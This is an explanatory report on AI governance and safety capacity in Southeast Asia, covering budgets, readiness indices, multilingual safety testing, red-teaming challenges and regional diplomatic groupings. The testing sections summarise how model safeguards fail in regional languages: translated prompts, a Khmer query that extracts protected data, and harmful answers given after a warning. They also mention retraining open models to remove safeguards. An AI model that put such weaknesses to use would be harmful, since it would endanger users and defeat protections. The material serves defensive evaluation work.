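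Chua and colleagues cite a $37 million allocation to Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, which serves as the country's AI safety institute, but do not say what period it covers. Even if Singapore spent the whole sum in one year, it would be less than half the British institute's annual budget, though Singapore has less than a tenth of Britain's population.

An ordinary regulator's spending on AI is harder to measure because its budget also covers its other work. Malaysia's National AI Office is easier to compare. The government set aside RM10 million (about $2.3 million) for it in the 2025 budget, less than a thirtieth of what the British institute gets each year. The office coordinates policy for the whole economy and was not set up to test models. Indonesia's data protection agency did not yet exist at the start of 2026.

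These sums are small compared with other public spending on AI. Japan, for example, has promised up to ¥1 trillion for a single domestic model. A team of twenty evaluators with rented computing power would cost a few million dollars a year. Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia could afford that if its government wanted such a team, but for Laos or Timor-Leste it would be a serious expense.

### What the readiness indices measure

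International organisations and research groups rank countries by how ready they are for AI. Roupakia and colleagues bring together six of these rankings. Two are especially useful here because they give very different results for the same countries.

| Country | Government AI Readiness Index (2023) | Global Index on Responsible AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 82.0 | 53.8 |
| Malaysia | 68.7 | 28.5 |
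| Thailand | 63.0 | 23.9 |
| Indonesia | 61.0 | 13.8 |
| Vietnam | 54.5 | 34.3 |
| Philippines | 52.0 | 35.5 |
| Brunei | 48.1 | No score |
| Laos | 33.1 | 1.7 |
| Cambodia | 31.9 | 11.3 |
| Myanmar | 30.9 | 0.6 |
| World average | 44.9 | 19.8 |

The first index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. Countries gain points for a national strategy, good regulation, fast networks and plentiful data. The second, from the Global Center on AI Governance, measures what countries do to protect human rights when they use AI, including oversight, redress and the skills of public officials.

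Indonesia is well ahead of Vietnam and the Philippines on the first index but far behind both on the second. A government can be ready to use AI without being ready to control it, so the first score alone can make a country look better prepared than it is. The second index comes closer to measuring the capacity that safety norms require, but it doesn't measure whether anyone in a country could evaluate a frontier model.

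UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is a guided review that does not rank countries. A country answers questions about its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, then publishes a report with recommendations. According to Roupakia and colleagues, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had completed it by mid-2025, and Laos and Vietnam had started. The reports are good for identifying missing institutions. For example, eight of the indicators that Roupakia and colleagues list concern data protection, and these would show that Indonesia has no data protection agency. The reports are less useful for judging how well an existing agency works, because the government under review helps supply the answers.

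All these measures also go out of date quickly. Roupakia and colleagues reviewed national policies up to March 2025 and found Vietnam's among the weakest, with no required risk assessments. The AI law that Vietnam passed nine months later requires them.

### What officials and the public worry about

The fullest study of the region's own views is the August 2025 report by Chua and colleagues, which the Brookings Institution published with AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that promotes AI safety in the region. AI Safety Asia held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, with about 30 panellists and more than 1,000 participants. At least one expert represented each Southeast Asian country. The researchers also reviewed policy documents and asked the panellists to check the country profiles.

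The researchers sorted the region into two groups. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam had national strategies and had adopted, or were close to adopting, general guidelines on AI. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had neither a finished strategy nor much regulation. Across both groups, the researchers found poor data, weak cybersecurity, tight budgets, too few specialists and policies that governments announced and then failed to carry out, and almost every country had overlooked frontier AI.

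Governments cared about AI for different reasons. In the Philippines, the main fear was job losses, because outsourced office work and call centres employ so many people there. Vietnam put data protection and cybersecurity first, which Chua and colleagues attribute to its difficult geopolitical position. In Myanmar and Timor-Leste, discussion centred on using AI for development and on misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime. Malaysia saw AI chiefly as a way to become a high-income country.

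AI Safety Asia also asked participants how governments should divide their resources between existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and societal harms such as job losses and misinformation. Close to 70% favoured prioritising the societal harms. The participants had chosen to attend an event on AI safety, so the general public may care even less about existential risk. But AI Safety Asia presented the two as competing priorities, although much of the work on them is the same. For example, a team that can test whether a model helps with hacking is also useful against ordinary criminals.

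Roupakia and colleagues studied public attitudes to AI. They used the 2021 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed about 125,000 people in 121 countries, and consulted 23 people from industry, universities and government in June and July 2025. Gallup described AI to respondents as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, then asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

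In Southeast Asia, 33% of respondents said AI would mostly help and 27% said it would mostly harm. The share expecting help was 39% worldwide and 57% in East Asia. Within Southeast Asia, that share was highest in Vietnam (50%), Thailand (49%) and Singapore (48%), while in Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia more people expected harm than help. Across the region, 53% of people with tertiary education expected AI to help, compared with 26% of those with only primary schooling. So did 36% of men and 30% of women, and in Cambodia the gap between men and women was 17 percentage points.

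Data theft worried people much more. In Southeast Asia, 43% were "very worried" that someone could steal their personal information online, about twice the global figure of 21%. Those who were very worried were less hopeful about AI.

Gallup did these interviews before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show public opinion in 2026. The mention of robots also probably made many people think of factories. In a 2025 Ipsos survey cited by Roupakia and colleagues, about 80% of respondents in Indonesia and Thailand said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos asked a different question, but its Indonesian result is so far from Gallup's 2021 result that it would be unwise to treat Indonesians as pessimists about AI now.

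Roupakia and colleagues also compared the poll with the readiness indices worldwide and found that optimism rose more clearly with a country's practical capacity, such as skilled officials and good infrastructure, than with its written policies. They infer that people trust what they can see working. But income could explain much of this pattern, since rich countries tend to have better infrastructure and more educated people. The pattern also fits Southeast Asia poorly. Malaysia and Indonesia both score above Vietnam on government readiness, yet their people were far less optimistic.

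### Capacity or priorities

Chua and colleagues suggest that Southeast Asian governments often miss international AI meetings because of limited administrative capacity or "more pressing developmental priorities". The remedy depends on the reason. Money and training should help officials who want to apply a safety norm but can't. But if officials would rather spend the money on something else, newly trained evaluators will have no work to do.

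Vietnam passed a comprehensive AI law while Malaysia, which has a much higher income per person and a higher readiness score, was still drafting a bill. If capacity were the main obstacle, we would expect richer and better-prepared states to move first, and Vietnam is the clearest exception. Vietnam hadn't issued a long series of guidelines beforehand either. AI Safety Asia's policy database listed 16 AI documents for Vietnam, compared with 45 for Singapore and 23 for the Philippines.

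Brunei, by contrast, has the second-highest income per person in the region, but Chua and colleagues describe it as a latecomer with voluntary rules, no national AI strategy and no seat at the first three AI summits. Its regulator formed a working group of 25 experts in May 2024, which had a draft guide ready by July, evidently because ASEAN had already written most of it. With fewer than half a million people, Brunei may be short of specialists despite its wealth, so it is weaker evidence against the capacity explanation than its income suggests.

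Japan has a larger economy than Britain and plenty of engineers, yet it gave its AI safety institute far fewer staff than Britain gave its own. The government could have paid for more but chose to spend the money on other things, including domestic AI development. Singapore, too, could write and enforce a general AI law if it wanted one.

Governments in the region also move fast against harms they rank highly, and online scams are the best example. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several border areas of Myanmar to hurt the scam compounds there. In Singapore, where victims lost about S$1.1 billion in 2024, parliament passed a law in January 2025 that lets police order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to send money to a scammer. Three governments responded just as quickly to sexualised deepfakes by blocking Grok.

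These cases support the view that priorities matter, but they don't rule out limited capacity as another reason for slow adoption. Cutting a power line or blocking a website takes political will and very little technical skill, whereas evaluating a frontier model takes a lot of skill, so a government might be slow to do it however much it cared.

Governments' priorities may themselves depend on capacity. Officials learn about scams from victims who go to the police, and about deepfakes from the news. No victims come forward when a model gets better at designing pathogens, so a government without testers has no way to find out. Roupakia and colleagues use the OECD's database of AI incidents to show that privacy, digital security and human rights are the region's leading problems, but the database is also biased towards visible harms because it relies on news reports.

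The two explanations apply to different stages of adoption. Political priorities largely decide who writes rules, and Vietnam's law shows that a middle-income country can write them early. Capacity matters more once officials have to apply the rules. Vietnam will be a good test in 2027, when its main deadlines for existing systems pass and the ministry must process paperwork from thousands of companies. If the ministry inspects systems and rejects some of the companies' assessments, the case that poorer states can't apply such norms will look weak. The capacity explanation will look much stronger if the ministry only keeps issuing identification codes through its portal.

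Both explanations lead to the same conclusion about frontier evaluation, which is expensive, competes with problems that voters can see, and involves developers based abroad. Even Chua and colleagues, who want the region to do more about frontier AI, rate planning for catastrophic risks as highly important but only moderately urgent. They want ASEAN to handle it so that national governments can concentrate on other things.

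### Pooling, borrowing and the cost in independence

Their main proposal is a regional taskforce on frontier and catastrophic risks. It would track new models, run emergency planning exercises and assemble technical experts to represent the region when international bodies set standards. After a review, it would close or merge into ASEAN's AI working group unless members renewed it. A small state would get advice it could never afford alone, and would lose little formal independence because the taskforce would only advise.

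Funding is a bigger concern. Chua and colleagues suggest drawing on Japanese and European funds for ASEAN, but a taskforce that depended on those funds might hesitate to criticise a Japanese model or to study a risk that the EU thought unimportant. The need for consensus could also slow the taskforce down, so Chua and colleagues suggest letting willing members go first under the "ASEAN Minus X" formula. But the Charter allows that formula only for economic commitments, so members would have to present AI safety as an economic matter or change the rules. The taskforce would also overlap with ASEAN AI Safe, and it is not yet clear that the region can staff even one such body.

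A second proposal is that Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines should lead research on AI safety and share the results, while other ASEAN members adopt what works. Singapore would do most of the work, at least at first. This arrangement would suit a health ministry in Phnom Penh that needs a tested method next month. However, Singapore would decide which risks to study, and a rich financial centre may give more attention to trading agents than to chatbots that advise farmers. Cambodia could limit this dependence by funding a few positions on the research team, which would give it some say in the choice of tests and bring trained people home afterwards.

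Relying on other countries' test results is even cheaper. If the British institute has already tested a model for help with biological weapons, the Philippines would gain little by repeating the work, because the result will be much the same there. Results on fraud, medical advice or election misinformation carry over less well, because they depend on language and local setting. The tested version may also differ from the one Filipinos use. And the Philippine government would have to trust both the testers' skill and the British government's willingness to share bad news about a company with which it has close ties.

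A government can reduce that reliance without matching the British budget. Three or four engineers could use free tools to rerun a sample of published tests on the public version of a model, and ask about any differences in the results. They could catch a careless or outdated report this way, though they couldn't discover a new danger. Roupakia and colleagues recommend shared auditing tools, common testing protocols and joint evaluation across borders, which would make such checks easier. Common protocols would also let a regulator in Jakarta compare a result from Singapore with one from Tokyo.

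Staff exchange reduces a country's independence the least in the long run, because the skills stay with the person who learned them. Chua and colleagues suggest secondments, internships and visiting research posts, and Singapore already runs courses on AI and cybersecurity for foreign officials. The host still chooses what visitors see, and is unlikely to give them access to unreleased models or secret test questions. The larger risk is that they don't go back to government. An engineer who returns to Vientiane after a year of testing models in Singapore will have offers from companies that pay several times her old salary, and the ministry will lose her to one of them unless it can give her a better post and something to test.

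## Testing AI systems in the region's languages

Southeast Asian governments can borrow testing software and many test questions from abroad, but few foreign testers check whether a chatbot behaves safely in Khmer or Tagalog. Singapore has led most of the region's work on this problem, through its own exercises and an international network of AI safety institutes. Since 2025, researchers in the region have also published test sets and safety filters for local languages.

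### Why safety in English may not carry over

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests. Both stages rely heavily on English. The training text contains far less Khmer than English, so the model may fail to detect that two Khmer phrases are requests for the same secret. The refusal training also includes few harmful requests in Khmer, so the model has to apply what it learned from English ones.

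Automatic graders can also be weak in the region's languages. Testers often use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether answers are safe, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge that handles Thai poorly may rate a harmful Thai answer as safe, so a test can understate the danger in the languages where the tested model is weakest.

Translation can also change what a test measures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an English prompt to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy" and sounds innocent, so the answer revealed little about how the model handles forgery requests in Malay. Translated tests can also miss local risks. A test written in English is unlikely to cover the Thai monarchy, a legally sensitive subject in Thailand.

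Poor language skills can also make a model look safe. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small Llama model that reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones. This was because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics, not because it was avoiding copyright infringement. A later version with better Yoruba might fail the same test.

### How a multilingual test works

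Vij and colleagues report a test that Singapore led for the international network and that followed the usual steps. The institutes chose five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. They defined an acceptable answer for each kind, then took 699 prompts from three existing test sets, one developed in Japan.

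People and translation software turned these into more than 6,000 new prompts in nine languages, and native speakers checked them. Translating prompts keeps the questions comparable across languages, but the translations can sound unlike anything a local person would ask. Writing new prompts in each language avoids this but makes the scores harder to compare.

Singapore's institute gave the models the prompts and collected the answers. A judge model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them too. When the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

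The institutes also measured how often people and judges disagreed. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, which reports a later joint test, use this formula:

$$\text{discrepancy rate} = \frac{\text{tasks on which the person and the judge disagree}}{\text{tasks that the person was able to grade}}$$

Suppose a Malay speaker reviews 156 tasks and finds six impossible to grade. If the judge disagrees with her on 30 of the other 150, the discrepancy rate is 30/150, or 20%.

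A low discrepancy rate can mislead, though. If 95 out of 100 answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe has a discrepancy rate of only 5%, yet it misses every unsafe answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that could arise by chance, so that judge scores 0, while perfect agreement scores 1. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, reports that the judge with the highest kappa on English prompts scored 0.80 on those prompts but only 0.65 on Korean translations.

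### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

In November 2024, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, invited 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology to look for cultural bias in AI models. The specialists came from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a family of models that Singapore develops for the region's languages.

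The specialists first agreed which biases mattered most in each country. Those from Vietnam, for example, chose gender, age and geography, while those from Malaysia chose ethnicity, religion and social class. They then questioned the models as ordinary users would and flagged 2,209 answers. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of these as biased, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). An online round in December added 1,887 accepted cases.

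Of the 1,335 cases, 69.4% were in regional languages. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' own language skills affected the result. The figure also doesn't measure how often the models failed in each language. If participants had asked twice as many questions in Thai as in English, they would have found about twice as many biased answers in Thai even if the model were equally safe in both languages. A more reliable finding is that 86.1% of the cases took a single message, so an ordinary user could easily come across such answers.

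IMDA and a security company, Terra Systems, ran a second challenge in January 2026, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data. Every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste took part, and ASEAN's working group on AI governance sent observers.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that a participant working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the data out of an app, while the same app revealed it immediately in response to a simple question in Khmer. This is a single case with a simulated app, so it can't show how common the problem is. IMDA planned to publish a full report later in the year.

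### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

The international network has ten members, including Japan, South Korea, Kenya, the United States and the EU. Singapore is the only one from Southeast Asia. The network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in late 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three joint tests: a pilot by the United States, Britain and Singapore in November 2024, the multilingual test in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for later joint tests and found none.

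The multilingual test covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, of which only Malay is native to Southeast Asia. On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of the English results. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages, by up to 14 percentage points for one model.

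In Malay, both models sometimes switched to Indonesian or English. Some answers began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which also happened in several other languages. The automated judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. Vij and colleagues found that the judge's grades differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese answers but on no more than 5% of Malay ones, so answers in a language with plenty of training data, such as Japanese, can still be hard to grade automatically. They ran the full test only once in most languages and had few annotators, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

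The agent test was harder. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, a large closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and a smaller open one passed 23%. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or made mistakes carrying it out. In English, such mistakes caused agents to fail about 30% of harmless tasks.

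Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages by safety. The two judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language, and usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The nine languages did not include Malay, Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents in Southeast Asia.

A country can take part in a joint test without having control over it. For the multilingual test, Singapore wrote the annotation guide, ran the models in all ten languages and led the analysis. Kenya graded answers in Kiswahili and contributed ten fraud tasks to the agent test, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either test. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role, so income alone doesn't explain how the work was divided. If Cambodia joined, it would probably start in a role like Kenya's, supplying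 Khmer speakers for a test designed in Singapore. Japan and Australia depended less on Singapore because they reran parts of the multilingual test themselves.

### Benchmarks and filters from the region

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as safety filters, which read a prompt or an answer and block it if it looks harmful. The test covered Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and paired every item with an English version. On general harmful prompts, the filters scored on average 5.7 points out of 100 lower in the regional languages than in English.

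The filters scored about 36 points lower on requests for content that breaks local taboos than on the general prompts, both in English and in the regional languages. This suggests that the filters' main weakness was in handling local culture rather than language. However, part of the drop may come from the scoring method, because the measure tends to fall when a set contains fewer harmful items, and the team counted ambiguous prompts as safe.

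Instructing a model to consider local norms helped only if the model already had knowledge of them. The instruction raised SEA-LION's score on taboo prompts in regional languages by 7.3 points but slightly lowered GPT-4o's. SEA-LION supports 13 regional languages, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which calls Singapore a "bright spot" for this kind of work.

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 malicious prompts in Thai. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and several that developers had tuned for Thai. Prompts about specifically Thai matters drew harmful answers more often than general prompts did. Closed models were mostly safer than open ones, and tuning a model for Thai or for the region did not reliably make it safer.

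Tasawong and colleagues' annotators could not agree on whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. The team left the prompts about the monarchy out of the public version to comply with Thai regulations. A filter that blocks such criticism might protect a user from prosecution, but it would also help the state to silence critics. Local testers know these norms better than foreigners do, but someone still has to decide whose view of them a model should follow.

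The region's poorer countries have the thinnest coverage. Tasawong and colleagues left out Khmer and Lao because they could find no annotators who met their standard. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a filter for eight of the region's languages but also omits both because its developers lacked benchmarks for them. *SEALGuard* (2025) covers Khmer and Lao, but with prompts translated from English by Google Translate.

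Tasawong and colleagues paid annotators $18 an hour. At that rate, 20 people could work 100 hours each for $36,000, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Finding and training 20 suitable Lao speakers would be harder. For Khmer, Japan's planned work with Cambodia on a language model could be a good place to start.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The best closed models are nearly as safe in languages with little training data as in languages with more, at least on translated questions. Lee and colleagues ran an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. They compared the rate of unsafe answers in three languages with little training data (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A positive figure in the table means that a model was less safe in the first group.

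| Model | Difference in unsafe answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |

These results have two weaknesses. The questions have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on them. The questions are also translated from English, so a model could do well and still fail on the local subjects that models did poorly on in the Thai test.

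In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues found that models gave less harmful content in Korean than in English, by about ten points on a 100-point scale. But the Korean answers were also about half as long. When the researchers cut elaborate prompts down to plain requests, the difference in harmful content shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. How testers phrase a request can therefore change which language looks safer.

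Open models still vary widely in how well their safeguards work across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translated prompts broke the safeguards of Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. In the same tests, Llama's safeguards failed most often in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found the opposite pattern in Tagalog, where Llama 3.1 8B gave five unsafe answers to 75 prompts but none to the same prompts in English. The two papers' results might differ because they used different prompts, judges and versions of Llama.

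This matters most to organisations that run open models on their own machines, perhaps to save money or keep data in-house. A provincial hospital in the Philippines that builds a Tagalog assistant on a small open model should test it in Tagalog, even if the model scores well in English.

### Singapore's institute, AI Verify and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the Digital Trust Centre, is based at Nanyang Technological University. It researches testing methods and runs joint exercises with other institutes, but has no power to act on its results. IMDA organises the red-teaming challenges and writes the related guidance.

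AI Verify is a toolkit that IMDA launched in 2022 for companies to test their own AI systems. Its software checks predictive models, such as one that scores loan applications, for fairness, robustness and explainability. The company also answers questions about how it manages the system. It gets a report it can show to customers, but AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't certify that a system is safe. Early users included the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines. Singapore used Project Moonshot, the companion tool for generative AI, to run its joint tests.

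In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the tools, launched a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with outside testing firms. *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, a web page by Resaro, one of those testing firms, describes the launch. All of this testing is voluntary. A company has to achieve a particular result only if someone with power over it requires one, such as a hospital that writes a minimum score into a contract.

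The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda published in May 2025, came out of a conference that included researchers from American and Chinese institutions. It sets priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. For risk assessment, it calls for more precise and repeatable measurement, which is needed because AI judges and people often disagree. The document does not commit any government or company to fund the research.

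### Whether the rest of the world needs regional testing

*AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) argues that a weakness in one language is "a vulnerability everywhere". Someone in London can exploit a weakness in Thai by translating a request, sending it to a chatbot and translating the answer back. On this view, every country benefits when testers in Bangkok find the weakness first.

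The argument has lost some force since it was made in February 2025. The safeguards in the best closed models now work almost as well on translated prompts as on the originals. The gap is larger in some open models, but a skilled attacker can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards and so doesn't need to prompt it in Thai. Weak safeguards in those models mainly endanger ordinary people who use them in Thai or Tagalog. That is reason enough for the region to test them, though the rest of the world has less reason to care.

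Ee and Kraprayoon's argument about local knowledge is stronger. The region's scam compounds took an estimated $3.5 billion from Americans alone in 2023. An evaluation of how much AI helps fraudsters should reflect how these groups work, and investigators in the region know that best. The joint tests also revealed a practical problem for other countries, since the automatic judge made many mistakes in French and Japanese too.

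Foreign buyers, including government officials, can't use the results to choose the safer model, because Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but not which score belongs to which. They wanted to improve methods, not rank models. The institutes could publish future scores by model name, because they need no permission to test open-weight models.

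## The Chinese-led and American-led groupings and who has joined them

In 2026 seven ASEAN members signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China initiated and will host in Shanghai. Singapore and the Philippines took part in Pax Silica, a grouping that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains AI depends on. Japan also belongs to it. Both projects include promises about safety or security, but they mostly concern who gets AI technology and from whom.

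### WAICO's aims and legal status

The Chinese government proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). On the same day, an AI conference in Shanghai released a broader plan that called AI "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join WAICO, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states, but no member of the G7.

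*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, six of which signed the agreement, lists more specific aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These are to widen access to AI, promote safe and ethical products, harmonise technical standards, make different suppliers' products work together and support open-source software.

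Common standards could help the poorer members. If hospitals in Vientiane and Phnom Penh buy X-ray software from different companies, a shared format would let them exchange images and results. But it would also favour companies that already use that format, so Chinese companies would gain a good deal if WAICO chose standards they already follow.

Neither account describes WAICO's organs, voting rules or membership dues, or mentions a duty to change national law. These details will determine how much influence Southeast Asian members have. If each of the 38 members had one vote, the seven ASEAN signatories would hold almost a fifth of the votes. If votes depended on contributions, China could probably outvote all seven. Who becomes director and who pays the staff will be better evidence of WAICO's independence than how the agreement describes it.

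WAICO's published aims on safety are very general. The 2025 action plan went further, proposing risk assessments, a system for testing AI and shared information about threats, but it is a policy document and does not require anyone to set these up. WAICO could take on such work under its aim of promoting safe AI, but it could also spend its whole budget on training courses and computing projects without departing from its stated purpose.

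China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it, and WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). All the Southeast Asian signatories therefore still had to approve it. A government that signs a treaty subject to ratification is not yet bound by its terms, although it should avoid acting against the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

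### Who signed in Southeast Asia

Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed on 16 July. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, and Laos sent its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Thongsavanh Phomvihane. Brunei and Vietnam signed in Beijing on 31 July. Brunei sent its communications minister, and Vietnam's acting head of embassy signed for Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Vietnam's signature has the same legal effect as Indonesia's, but Vietnam gave the event much less political prominence.

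The Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste signed on neither occasion. Eight countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37, and by November it had reached 38. The 38th signatory could in principle be one of these four.

The dispute with China over the South China Sea is an obvious reason for the Philippines to stay out of WAICO. It can't fully explain who joined, because Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam also have claims there that conflict with China's, and all three signed. They may have thought it worthwhile to join at the start, whatever their view of China. Brunei, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam had endorsed none of the AI summit texts, but WAICO makes them founding members, which could be valuable if members do write its rules.

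### China's direct offers to ASEAN

China also deals with ASEAN directly. At their summit in Manila on 16 November 2026, they designated 2027 as a year of AI cooperation. China's premier, Li Qiang, offered "AI plus" cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier pledges stronger AI cooperation with ASEAN* (2026). In Chinese policy, the phrase means using AI across ordinary industries, such as farming or transport.

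Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) gives two examples of existing AI cooperation. The disease control centre in the Chinese border city of Chongzuo and neighbouring Vietnamese provinces use a bilingual AI platform to detect outbreaks early. In Laos and Cambodia, local partners worked with a Chinese company to build a platform that combines satellite images, drones and ground sensors to improve crop growing. Both are development projects that address problems that matter more to most people in the region than frontier AI does.

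They also raise ordinary safety questions. A disease platform that works less well in Vietnamese than in Chinese could miss an outbreak on one side of the border, and a farmer could lose a harvest by following bad advice. The partners could address both problems by publishing error rates for each language and crop. Xu Liping, a Southeast Asia specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that governance would be a major area of future cooperation but training and exchanges could come first. The summit outcome documents that the newspaper lists cover the two sides' partnership, energy and forestry, so the year of AI cooperation does not yet have a published programme on safety.

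### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department calls Pax Silica its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence (SI) and supply chain security" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *How Trump's Pax Silica AI Hub Deal Could Impact Indigenous Peoples*). The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not only systems smarter than people. The grouping's founding declaration covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models.

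On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the State Department's account in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect two kinds of asset:

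- sensitive technologies, including software, materials, components, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage
- critical infrastructure, including ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them

An advanced chip belongs to the first group, and so does the knowledge of how to make it. The port of Singapore, through which the chip might pass, belongs to the second. The signatories want stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both from "undue access, influence or control". They also plan five working groups:

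1. policies that favour innovation
2. the use of AI in important industries
3. cooperation along the supply chain
4. secure industrial sites and supply-chain hubs
5. the security and resilience of AI

The declaration does not immediately restrict any trade, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories also did not specify how they would carry it out. In March the State Department had said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from the records it examined how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent. Pax Silica has a clearer purpose than WAICO, but its partners can't yet count on the money.

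The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 but was not among the ten signatories in November. Its absence doesn't mean that it has left, since the State Department counts more than 20 allies in the grouping and most of them were missing from the first list. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were preparing to sign within days. The State Department presented the event as a retreat for founders, which may explain why some later members were absent, although India signed despite also joining after the launch.

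Domestic politics may also have mattered. The Philippine government was still negotiating the terms of a large industrial hub under Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against it. Before Donald Trump's visit, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said the hub was not on the agenda for their meeting (Smith, 2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*). Signing another Pax Silica text that week would have been awkward. The Philippines is best described as a participant that has accepted the grouping's general aims but did not join the first round of the November declaration.

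### Membership compared

The table shows both groupings beside Japan's Hiroshima Process Friends Group.

| Country | WAICO agreement | San Francisco Declaration, first signatories | Hiroshima Friends Group, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Signed 31 July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Cambodia | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Laos | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | Yes |
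| Malaysia | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | Yes |
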